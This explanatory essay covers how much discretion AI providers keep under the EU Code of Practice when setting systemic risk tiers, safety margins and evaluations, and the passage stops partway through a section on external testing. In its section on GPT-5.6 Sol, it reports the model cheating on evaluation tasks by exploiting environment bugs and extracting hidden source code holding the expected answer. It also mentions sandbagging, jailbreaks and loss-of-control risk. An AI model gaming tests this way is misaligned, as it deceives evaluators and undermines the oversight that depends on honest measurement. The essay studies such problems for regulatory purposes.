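# Provider discretion in systemic risk determinations under the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

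## What must a provider decide about systemic risk, and under which rules?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of voluntary commitments that developers of AI models can use to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. It has three chapters, covering transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Safety and Security Chapter is for the few companies with the most advanced models. Under this chapter, each company decides whether a model's large-scale risks are acceptable before putting it on the EU market. The Act calls these companies "providers", and those that have signed the Code are Signatories. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises all of them, whether or not they have signed.

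### Which models, and which duties

A general-purpose AI model, such as the model behind a chatbot, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. Every provider of such a model must prepare technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. A provider whose model carries "systemic risk" has further obligations, beginning with notifying the Commission.

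Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the model's reach, or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies and users that depend on the model. The European Commission describes systemic risks more simply as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given point in time, or from other models with an equivalent impact, so the category changes as models improve.

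The European Commission's *Article 51*, which follows the law as consolidated on 27 July 2026, classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes high-impact capabilities when training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (ten trillion trillion single calculations). To contest this presumption, a provider must show from the model's capabilities that the model presents no systemic risk despite the computation used to train it, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

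The number of companies this covers is unsettled. The experts who drafted the Safety and Security Chapter assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 providers. In a statement published with the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the computation threshold within a few years and urge the Commission to update the threshold. The Commission has the power to do so, but the threshold in the July 2026 text is still 10^25. If it stays there, many more companies may have to make these judgements than the drafters assumed.

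*Article 55* of the AI Act, published online by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, sets out four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, where testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, and track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. Finally, they must give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate protection against cyberattack.

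Article 55 sets no level of risk above which a provider must hold a model back, and it does not name a particular test. It also does not use the word "acceptable", which is central to the rest of this subject.

Article 56 leaves the detail to codes of practice. Under the text as amended in July 2026, which the compliance company Holistic AI reproduces in *Article 56*, the AI Office encourages and facilitates the drafting of these codes. They should cover how providers identify, assess and manage systemic risks, in proportion to their severity and probability, and should include performance indicators "as appropriate". The Commission must publish an assessment of whether a code is adequate. If the AI Office had found the code inadequate, the Commission could have set common rules itself.

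### What the Code is, and what signing it does

The Commission received the finished Code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the deadline in Article 56. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts developed it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, academics and civil society organisations. Nine of the experts led the work on safety and security, and *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists them as the chairs and vice-chairs of three working groups.

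Signing the Code has a limited legal effect. Article 55(2) allows a provider to rely on a code of practice to show that it meets its duties until a harmonised standard is available. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request for use with EU law. A provider that complies with one has a presumption of conformity, which means it is presumed to meet the duties that the standard covers. A Signatory has no such presumption. Adherence to the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", according to the Code's objectives, which the Future of Life Institute reprints in its *Code of Practice Explorer*. In principle, the Commission could therefore find that a Signatory had breached the Act even if it had kept every commitment.

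In the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, confirm that the Code is an adequate way for Signatories to demonstrate compliance. The Commission also promises Signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other providers. A provider that does not sign has the same duties under Article 55 but must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

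On 9 September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the Code. They include the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, and the prominent European companies Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. The other 13 are WRITER, ServiceNow, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Dweve, Almawave, Bria AI, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta.

xAI has signed only the Safety and Security Chapter and must prove by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) put the first group of signatories at 26, and the list has since become shorter. The number of signatories overstates how many companies are making decisions about systemic risk, because the safety commitments apply only to providers of models with systemic risk, and Article 56 lets the others adhere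 only to the general duties.

Meta announced before the first signatures that it would not sign the Code. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are also missing from the Commission's list of signatories. Article 55 of the AI Act still binds all four companies for any model with systemic risk that they place on the EU market.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, and for models already on the market in August 2025 it must wait until August 2027. Recital 31 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, confirms that only the Commission has authority over general-purpose AI models. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the Commission's powers range from requests for information to recalls.

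### The chain of decisions

A Signatory must first write a Safety and Security Framework, the standing rules by which it assesses and reduces systemic risk in all its models. It must approve the Framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the market. It then fully assesses each model before release, and again when something important changes. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, such as a given amount of training computation.

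The assessment begins with identifying risks. Under the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, every Signatory must assess four specified systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk: the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more damaging
- loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure
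- harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of high-stakes decision-makers

Beyond these four, the Signatory also searches for risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It examines their nature and sources and decides which of them count as systemic. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that seven members of the European Parliament who had helped to negotiate the Act objected to the third draft because the assessment of various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary". The published chapter requires a Signatory to consider such risks, but the Signatory still makes the initial decision about which of them meet the definition.

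For each identified risk, the Signatory writes scenarios of how harm could come about. For cyber offence, one scenario might be that a small criminal group uses the model to find flaws in hospital software and write code that exploits them.

The next step is analysis. The Signatory gathers information that does not depend on the model, such as incident records and forecasts. It also evaluates the model, which in the example could mean having it try to break into a practice network. This evaluation includes elicitation, which means trying to bring out the model's full abilities so that a weak test does not make it look harmless. The Signatory then models the paths to harm and estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be. The estimate may be a number or a verbal score such as "moderate". Monitoring after release adds further evidence to the analysis.

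The Signatory compares the results with the acceptance criteria in its Framework. For the four specified risks, these criteria must include systemic risk tiers, which the Signatory defines mainly by what a model can do. It adds a safety margin for uncertainty and makes its acceptance determination, deciding whether the risks are acceptable individually and together.

If the risks are acceptable, the Signatory may proceed. If they are not, or if it can foresee that they soon will not be, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding. It may also have to withhold the model, restrict access to it or withdraw it. The imaginary model might fail its first assessment, then pass once the company has limited its hacking functions to vetted users and tested whether that restriction holds.

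As the last step, the Signatory must give the AI Office access to a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The report gives a detailed justification for the conclusion, the conditions under which it would no longer hold, and the results of the evaluations. If the AI Office considers the Signatory to be acting in good faith, the Signatory may provide the full report up to 15 business days later, provided that it sends an interim version with the justification without delay. The Signatory generally sends an update on its most capable models at least every six months. The chapter does not require the AI Office's approval before release.

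The dispute over provider discretion concerns three of a Signatory's decisions: where it sets its risk tiers, how it evaluates its model, and whether it judges the risk acceptable.

### "Appropriate", "best practice" and "state of the art"

The chapter rarely defines these decisions in numbers. It relies on three terms, and much of the argument is about how strictly to read them. "Appropriate" means "suitable and necessary" for the purpose of assessing or reducing systemic risk, and a provider may meet this standard through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. "Best practice" means the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best available at a given time. "State of the art" means "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".

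Model evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimates must be at least state of the art, while the risk tiers and the safety margin must be "appropriate". A measure can be appropriate if it follows best practice, which is what the providers themselves accept. On a generous reading, the companies under supervision therefore jointly set the standard for their own tiers.

"Suitable and necessary" can also be read more strictly, as referring to a purpose, so that a tier that does not help keep risk acceptable would fail the definition no matter how many companies used it. Signatories also recognise in the opening recitals that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A Signatory that relies on a particular practice must keep a record of its reasons for choosing it, which the AI Office can ask to see.

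Neither reading settles what "acceptable" means. The glossary does not define the word. It defines acceptance criteria as the criteria Signatories use to decide whether the risks from their models are acceptable, so each Signatory must still decide what "acceptable" means.

Critics object that the company that builds a model also sets the risk limit, chooses the tests and announces the result, which they say amounts to self-certification.

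Industry argues that detailed rules on thresholds and tests would be unworkable because models differ so much from one another, and would soon be out of date because models and testing methods change so quickly.

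## How freely can a provider set its own risk tiers and acceptance criteria?

The Code specifies the form of a provider's risk limits but lets the provider decide how much risk to accept. Measure 4.1 of the Safety and Security Chapter, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, sets out what the acceptance criteria must contain and how a Signatory must apply them. Under Measure 4.2, the decision to proceed depends on the result of applying those criteria. Neither measure sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk.

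### What a tier must contain

A Signatory must define systemic risk tiers for each of the four specified systemic risks, even where the risk is hard to measure. For any other systemic risk it has identified, it may use different acceptance criteria if tiers are not suitable. This exception makes practical sense because, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out, capability-based criteria are a poor fit for risks to fundamental rights, which a model's performance alone does not reveal.

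Every tier must describe model capabilities. The Signatory may add the model's propensities (such as a tendency to deceive), risk estimates or "other suitable metrics". The tiers must also be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as a template that companies can adapt. In it, a model reaches the tier for cyber offence when it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR stresses that the Code does not prescribe this tier or any other in the template.

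A capability tier is an indirect measure of risk. Other safety-critical industries usually set limits on harm itself, based on both its severity and its likelihood. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of American aviation, where a failure that prevents continued safe flight should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. METR's cyber tier sets no such limit. It does not depend on how many criminals would use the model or how well their targets could defend themselves, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that capability thresholds often neglect such factors.

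A Signatory cannot ignore those factors altogether, because its acceptance determination must take account of its separate estimate of the risk. But the tier itself need not include that estimate or any measure of how safely the model behaves. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service, has proposed combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks. The Code permits this combination, which would fit under "other suitable metrics", but does not require it.

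The glossary does not define "measurable", and METR's template shows how differently a company could apply the word to different risks. For cyber offence, the company can count how many challenges the model solves. For biological and chemical weapons, the tier is expert-level guidance that significantly raises a non-expert's chance of causing more than 100 deaths. Nobody can test that directly, so under the template a model reaches the tier if it scores about as well on biology tests as three earlier models whose developers had already taken precautions. For sabotage by the model, the template lists unacceptable outcomes but no test for them. For harmful manipulation, METR left the tier blank, with a note that a measurable one should go there.

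METR acknowledges that some descriptions in its draft template do not show how a company would measure the tier. This difficulty is general. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), existing thresholds for AI risk, including those in companies' own frameworks, are largely qualitative, based on capabilities, or both. The requirement that tiers be measurable should rule out any tier that no test result could confirm, but it still allows tiers that depend heavily on how the company interprets its tests.

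The rule requiring an unreached tier means that a Signatory whose model reaches the highest tier must define another above it. The Signatory must also estimate in its Framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The estimate may be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and the Signatory must explain its assumptions. However, the unreached-tier rule does not limit how far away the next tier may be, so taken alone it would allow a Signatory to set a single tier so high that no model would reach it for years.

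### What the provider must justify

The main obstacle to setting such a distant tier is the duty to justify it. A Signatory must explain how it will use its tiers to decide whether risks are acceptable, and why using them "ensures" that each identified risk and the overall risk are acceptable.

A provider's duty to justify which risks it accepts puts some limit on how high it can set a tier, but many different levels could still satisfy that duty. Suppose a provider's only cyber tier is the ability to shut down a national power grid without human help. A model well below that tier might still help a criminal group attack dozens of hospitals. The provider would have to explain why it considers this risk acceptable, and if it could not, its criteria would fail Measure 4.1.

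The company must also make this argument without an agreed meaning of "acceptable". According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major AI governance framework has specified acceptable risk in measurable terms, or how to verify that a company has met such a threshold. Ziosi and colleagues cite the British nuclear industry, which does have fixed limits. A risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Under the Code, a Signatory chooses its own limits as well as estimating the risk, whereas a nuclear operator can only argue about the estimate.

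The Signatory must judge the overall risk as well as each risk separately. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks often omit the criteria for this overall judgement or leave them implicit. They also say it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. Under the wording of Measure 4.1 it should, because each identified risk must be acceptable. A provider therefore cannot offset a high cyber risk with a low biological one.

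There is no settled way to combine several acceptable risks into one judgement. One option METR lists is to cap the yearly chance of a particular disaster, for example at 10% for a model enabling someone to damage critical infrastructure. A provider could set the cap at 1% instead, and the Code does not say which cap would be appropriate.

### The safety margin

When it applies its criteria, a Signatory must include a safety margin. The margin must be appropriate for the risk and take account of limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

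- the sources of risk, for example if the model's capabilities improve after the assessment
- the assessment itself, for example if the testers failed to bring out everything the model can do
- the safeguards, for example if users find ways around them

The Code does not say how large the safety margin must be or what form it should take. A provider could set its trigger below the level that worries it, use the pessimistic end of its test results, or add more safeguards than its central estimate calls for. It could also consider an uncertainty and conclude that only a small margin is needed to allow for it. The provider must give details of the margin in its Model Report.

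Even so, the requirement goes beyond what many companies do. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often fail to include safety margins. Leaving one out would break a clear rule, but a provider could still argue that a very small margin was appropriate.

The table separates the fixed parts of these decisions from those that a provider must justify or may choose.

| Subject | What the Code fixes | What the provider must justify | What the provider may choose |
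|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that need tiers | All four specified systemic risks | Any other criteria it uses for further risks | The content of those other criteria |
| Content of a tier | Measurable model capabilities | Why using the tier keeps the risk acceptable | The capability, the test and the level |
| Number of tiers | At least one that the model has not reached | Why these tiers are enough | How many tiers there are and how far apart |
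| Safeguards for each tier | A high-level description in the Framework | Why the risk is acceptable with the safeguards in place | Which safeguards to use |
| Safety margin | Coverage of three kinds of uncertainty | Why the margin is appropriate | Its size and the method of calculation |
| Overall risk | A judgement in addition to the one on each risk | Why the criteria keep the overall risk acceptable | How to combine the risks |
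| Decision to proceed | No going ahead unless the provider finds the risks acceptable | The finding, in detail, in the Model Report | How much risk counts as acceptable |
| Changes to the Framework | A changelog, version number and date | How and why it made the change | When to make it, and whether to tighten or loosen a tier |

### What happens when a model reaches a tier

A risk can still be acceptable after a model reaches a tier. Under Measure 1.1, the Framework must describe, at a high level, the safeguards the company would need once a model reaches each tier. When a model reaches a tier, the company puts those safeguards in place, assesses the model again and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

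Under METR's template, before a company develops a model that reaches the cyber tier, it must have security good enough to stop most attackers from stealing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work. Before release, it must check the identity of users who want the advanced hacking functions, monitor for criminal use and train the model to refuse harmful requests. Once it has done all this, the company can release the model if it judges the risk acceptable.

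According to the legal information service Lexis+, the draft under discussion in spring 2025 called for providers to separate risks into acceptable and unacceptable tiers. The final Measure 4.1 does not contain this division. A provider may still decide not to release any model above a certain tier, but the Code does not require it to set such a cutoff.

Even if a model stays below every tier, the company must consider everything it has learned from identifying and analysing the risk before it concludes that the risk is acceptable. For example, if a model scores below the cyber tier but incident reports show criminals using a similar model to break into hospitals, the company must take those reports into account.

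Measure 4.2 makes that conclusion a condition for developing, using or releasing a model, with no exception for commercial pressure or a competitor's release. According to Henry Papadatos's *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the Code does not cover a model that a company trains and uses only for its own research.

The prohibition in Measure 4.2 depends on the provider's own judgment of whether the risk is acceptable. A provider that released a model after finding its risk unacceptable would plainly break its commitment, and the AI Office could establish this without deciding how much risk is acceptable. But if the provider had judged the risk acceptable on weak grounds, the AI Office would have to challenge the criteria, evidence or reasoning behind that judgment.

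### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a company's Framework has a cyber tier that requires extra safeguards once a model succeeds in at least 50% of attempts at a hacking test. The company runs the test ten times, and the model succeeds four times. Has the model reached the tier?

If the company uses the observed success rate, the answer is no, because 40% is below 50%. But ten runs are a small sample, and a model that truly succeeds half the time would still score four or fewer in about 38% of such tests.

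A more cautious company could calculate a range for the true success rate. One standard method is the 95% Wilson interval. If *p* is the observed success rate, *n* the number of runs and *z* equals 1.96, the ends of the interval are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For four successes in ten runs, this gives a range of about 17% to 69%. If the company uses the upper end as its safety margin, it must treat the tier as reached and add the safeguards. The other company does not have to add them, even though its model, tier and test results are the same.

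More testing reduces the disagreement, as the table shows.

| Successes | 95% Wilson interval | Tier reached on the observed rate? | Tier reached on the upper end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 17% to 69% | No | Yes |
| 40 of 100 | 31% to 50% | No | No, but only just |
| 41 of 100 | 32% to 51% | No | Yes, but only just |

With 40 successes in 100 runs, the upper end is 49.8%, so both companies find that the model has not reached the tier, though one more success would change the cautious company's answer. The methods agree here because chance affects the result much less over 100 runs. A model with a true success rate of 50% would succeed 40 times or fewer only about 3% of the time.

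The Code requires a safety margin but no particular statistic. The company that relied on the observed rate of 40% would not break the Code by declining to use a Wilson interval. It would have to show that it had allowed for uncertainty in some other way, for instance by setting the tier at 50% when it was only concerned about rates of 70% or more. If it had made no allowance, it would have no safety margin, and the AI Office could say so without favouring a particular formula. The Code's separate rules on evaluation quality also affect whether ten runs are enough.

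The margin must also cover uncertainties other than chance. Suppose the company believes that skilled attackers using better software around the model could raise its success rate by ten percentage points. A score of 40 out of 100 would then suggest a true rate of about 50%, which is the level of the tier. The interval does not capture this, because it measures the variation between runs of the same test, not how far the test understates the model's success rate.

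### Do criteria set in advance bind a provider?

Supporters of the Code see the requirement to make these decisions in advance as a safeguard. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, accepts that providers decide what level of risk is acceptable, but argues that because they must define their criteria beforehand, they "cannot adjust their level of tolerance flexibly ahead of deployment decisions". In AI Frontiers, Papadatos likewise describes the tiers as a form of pre-commitment, because a company must decide in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable, when it might otherwise have decided around the time of release.

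Setting limits early matters because a provider is under the most pressure to be lenient just before a release, when it has already paid for training and announced a date. Its safety staff can then cite a specific limit that the provider set earlier.

But Measure 1.3 allows a Signatory to update its Framework, and it does not limit updates to those that make the criteria stricter. In the invented example, the cautious company finds on 1 March that its model, planned for release on 1 April, has reached the 50% tier. On 10 March it raises the tier to 70%. The model has not changed, but even the upper end of its interval, 69%, is now below the tier, so the company no longer needs the extra safeguards.

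If the company made this change, it would have to record how and why it had updated the Framework, with a version number and a date, and give the AI Office unredacted access to the new version within five business days of approving it. The AI Office would already have the old version, including the company's forecast of when it would pass the tier. If the company had predicted in January that it would reach the tier in March, and then raised the tier in March, the AI Office could see this and would probably ask why.

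The new tier must also meet the same tests as the old one. The company has to justify again why using it ensures the risk is acceptable, and the updated Framework as a whole must remain at least state of the art. A changelog entry such as "the model scored too high" would not count as that justification, even though it explains why the tier changed.

How late a company may make such a change is less clear. A company must approve its Framework at least two weeks before release, but this deadline can be read in two ways. If it applies to the version that governs the release, the company could not loosen a tier in the last two weeks, and the AI Office would normally have about a week with the new version before release. If it applies only to the original Framework, the company could change a tier the day before release and inform the AI Office afterwards. Measure 1.3 contains no separate waiting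 period that would settle the question.

Updates allow a provider to correct mistaken limits, such as a tier that new research shows was in the wrong place, and to replace tests that have become too easy to distinguish between models. The Code therefore requires a Signatory to reassess its Framework at least every 12 months after release, and sooner if, for example, a serious incident suggests that a model's risks are not acceptable. This assessment must also list any occasions on which the Signatory failed to follow its Framework, with the reasons.

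CSET's claim is therefore too strong. A provider can adjust its tolerance before a release, but it must record the change and defend it to the AI Office. That will deter a provider with no respectable reason for the change, but it will do less to stop one that can find a plausible technical argument for the tolerance it wants. Outsiders may also have little information for judging the change, since the Code requires a provider to publish only a summary of its Framework, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

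### Can a regulator enforce "appropriate"?

If a provider can defend almost any tier as "appropriate", the duty to justify its criteria will not restrain it much. Legal commentators agree that the wording is open to interpretation, but differ on how far the law can give it a definite meaning.

In Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), Gustavo Gil Gasiola calls the Act's obligations for general-purpose AI models considerably vague. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, goes further and argues that the Act builds the uncertainty about systemic risk into the law, as a flexible yet uncertain legal category, instead of resolving it. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) identifies a similar problem in the Act's rules for AI systems, where the criteria are often so abstract that part of the concrete risk assessment falls to the provider or the organisation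 using the system.

Companies can make the problem worse by repeating the open terms in their own documents. The review *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company for promising to bring risks to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level, which it calls "vague and discretionary" wording. It recommends that the company state the greatest risk it will accept, ideally as a probability and a severity of harm. The Code permits this but also accepts risk estimates expressed in words.

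The case for an objective standard starts from the stricter reading of "appropriate", under which a tier must help to keep risk acceptable, whatever the company sincerely believes. The opening recitals support this reading. Under them, Signatories are to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, and the precautionary principle is especially important where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment. On this reading, a company could not defend a lenient tier merely by saying that nobody had proved the danger.

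*Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm Under the EU AI Act* offers a way to make the standard more concrete by connecting the Act's open terms with precaution, proportionality and a principle from safety regulation that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A regulator using that principle could ask whether a further safeguard was available, how much it would reduce the risk and what it would cost. The regulator and the provider can both bring evidence on these questions. However, the chapter does not adopt the principle by name, and a provider could dispute that it applies.

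The courts may have to decide between these readings. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), the commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, says that many of the most consequential provisions in this part of the Act "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation".

The AI Office can check whether a specified risk has no tier, whether a tier is impossible to measure, whether a company has left mitigations out of its safety margin, or whether it has ignored its own criteria, all without taking a view on how much risk society should bear. It would be much harder to show that a tier set at 50% should have been set at 30%, because the AI Office would have to argue that the higher level leaves too much risk, and the law gives no figure to start from.

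Comparing companies' tiers could help. Signatories must give the AI Office their full Frameworks, so it can see when one company's tier is far more lenient than the others' and ask that company why. But if all of them set their tiers too high, the AI Office could not detect the problem by comparison and would have to rely on the purpose of the rules and its own evidence of harm.

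## How freely can a provider choose its evaluations and evaluators?

A tier has an effect only if the provider's tests can show that a model has reached it. Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3 of the Safety and Security Chapter (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute) set a high scientific standard for those tests. But the provider chooses both the tests and the outside organisations that test the model before release.

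### What the tests must achieve

Evaluations must be state of the art and suit both the model and the risk. A Signatory may use question sets, practical tasks, simulations, adversarial testing or "human uplift studies", in which researchers compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model. Some testing must be open-ended, so that testers can find behaviour nobody thought to look for.

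The full assessment before release must also meet Appendix 3, from which the lighter tests between assessments are exempt. Under Appendix 3, every evaluation needs three qualities:

- internal validity: the result is as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting, with no flaws of method that could undermine it
- external validity: the result is a suitable guide to how the model behaves outside the test
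- reproducibility: other researchers can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions

Article 55 of the Act calls for model evaluations to follow "standardised protocols", but Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) noted that no standards yet existed to promote the quality of these evaluations. The Code requires three of the four qualities they proposed. These do not amount to a protocol, so two companies could each run a valid test of hacking ability and get results that nobody can compare.

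Elicitation must also be state of the art and minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). The Signatory might allow the model more computation per answer, give it better tools or train it further on the task. The Signatory must at least match the skill of the people who would misuse the model in the Signatory's risk scenarios, and use software and tools equivalent to those that users are likely to connect to the model.

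The provider writes those scenarios, so it has some influence over how hard it must test. A scenario about a lone amateur calls for less skilled elicitation than one about a criminal group with paid programmers. But the provider cannot lower the standard very far this way, because elicitation must be state of the art whoever the attacker is.

A provider that relies on safeguards to judge a risk acceptable must test them against attacks. Testers might try jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's rules, or fine-tuning, which is further training that can remove its refusals. The more the provider's judgment depends on a safeguard, the more thorough this testing must be.

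Testing teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. The Code gives a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field as indications of this. Teams also need adequate access to the model, enough computing power to repeat their tests, and engineers who can fix bugs that would make the model look weaker than it is. For most risks and methods, the Code treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate testing period. This figure is an example, so a shorter period would not automatically breach the Code, but the provider would need a good reason for it.

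### What the provider decides

The Code does not prescribe a particular test, scoring rule or number of runs. Its definition of internal validity mentions large enough samples and repeated runs, but only as ways a provider may demonstrate validity.

Even so, the definition makes it hard to defend the ten-run hacking test in the earlier example. Automated runs are usually cheap, so a provider that stopped at ten would struggle to show that its result was as accurate as scientifically possible. A small sample might be defensible in a study that has to recruit trained biologists, because adding participants is much more expensive.

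The provider has even more discretion when it turns test results into an estimate of risk, because Measure 3.4 allows purely qualitative estimates. A provider may write "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high" instead of giving a range of percentages and a range of losses in euros. One company might use "unlikely" for a 1% chance and another for a 20% chance, and Measure 3.4 does not expressly require either to say which it means.

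*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, but do not have to disclose these as decisions. It proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

Her criticism is partly right. The Model Report must describe the tests, the scoring and the elicitation, but the Code does not expressly require it to list the alternatives that the provider rejected. However, Measure 10.1 requires Signatories to keep records for the AI Office that include the key decisions in their risk assessments, so the AI Office can find out about a rejected alternative if it knows to ask.

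### One model, three results

A recent test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a scoring rule can matter. METR (2026) tested the model, then OpenAI's new flagship, before its release and published a summary on 26 June. It tried to measure the model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a person would need, so the horizon does not show how long the model itself can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

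METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. It then fitted a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, a logistic curve of this kind can take the form:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

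When *t* equals *h*, the success rate is one half. A strong model completes nearly all the short tasks, so its horizon depends heavily on how it does on the longest ones.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as getting a better score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the model's time horizon in two other ways.

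The table applies the three results to two hypothetical loss-of-control tiers, set at horizons of 20 and 50 hours.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | 20-hour tier reached? | 50-hour tier reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Not on the estimate, but yes on the upper end | No, even on the upper end |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes | Yes |
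| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | None published | Yes | Yes |

A provider that saw only the first result, 11.3 hours, could reasonably conclude that little had changed, since Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, had about the same result. An estimate of 71 hours would mean that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a programmer nearly two weeks of work. At 270 hours, those tasks would take nearly seven weeks, and a provider with any tier for autonomous work would probably have to treat the model as having reached it.

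For the 20-hour tier, a cautious provider that uses the upper end of the interval as its safety margin would add safeguards under all three scoring rules. That margin does not work for the 50-hour tier. As in the hacking example, the interval covers only chance, so the provider would need a separate allowance in case its scoring rule is wrong.

The right rule depends on the risk. Counting cheating as failure makes sense when assessing whether the model can do honest engineering work. But for cyber offence or loss of control, finding a hole in the test environment may itself be evidence of a dangerous ability or tendency, and marking it as a failure makes the model look safer. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval for that result reaches 11,400 hours, or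 more than five years of full-time work.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgement may well be sound, but the outside evaluator's conclusion about a threshold depended partly on the provider's own results.

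Under the Code, a provider that reported only the 11.3-hour figure would have to explain its scoring rule and give the AI Office at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the model had cheated in one run out of ten, there would be a 59% chance that none of five samples showed it. The provider must also hand over any run that materially informs the understanding of a risk, but the provider initially judges which runs are material. The AI Office may ask for more samples.

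This measure has problems besides cheating. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving no clear upper limit. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic because a computer scores them all and few penalize mistakes. METR has acknowledged these differences from real work, and documenting them is one way a provider can demonstrate external validity under the Code.

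*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for METR by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026), reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. A provider could therefore use the best test available, as the Code requires, and still get a result that the test's designers do not trust. The Code addresses this by requiring a safety margin, but the provider sets its size.

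### When outsiders must test the model

In addition to its own tests, a Signatory must have qualified independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk before release. Appendix 3.5 allows two exceptions.

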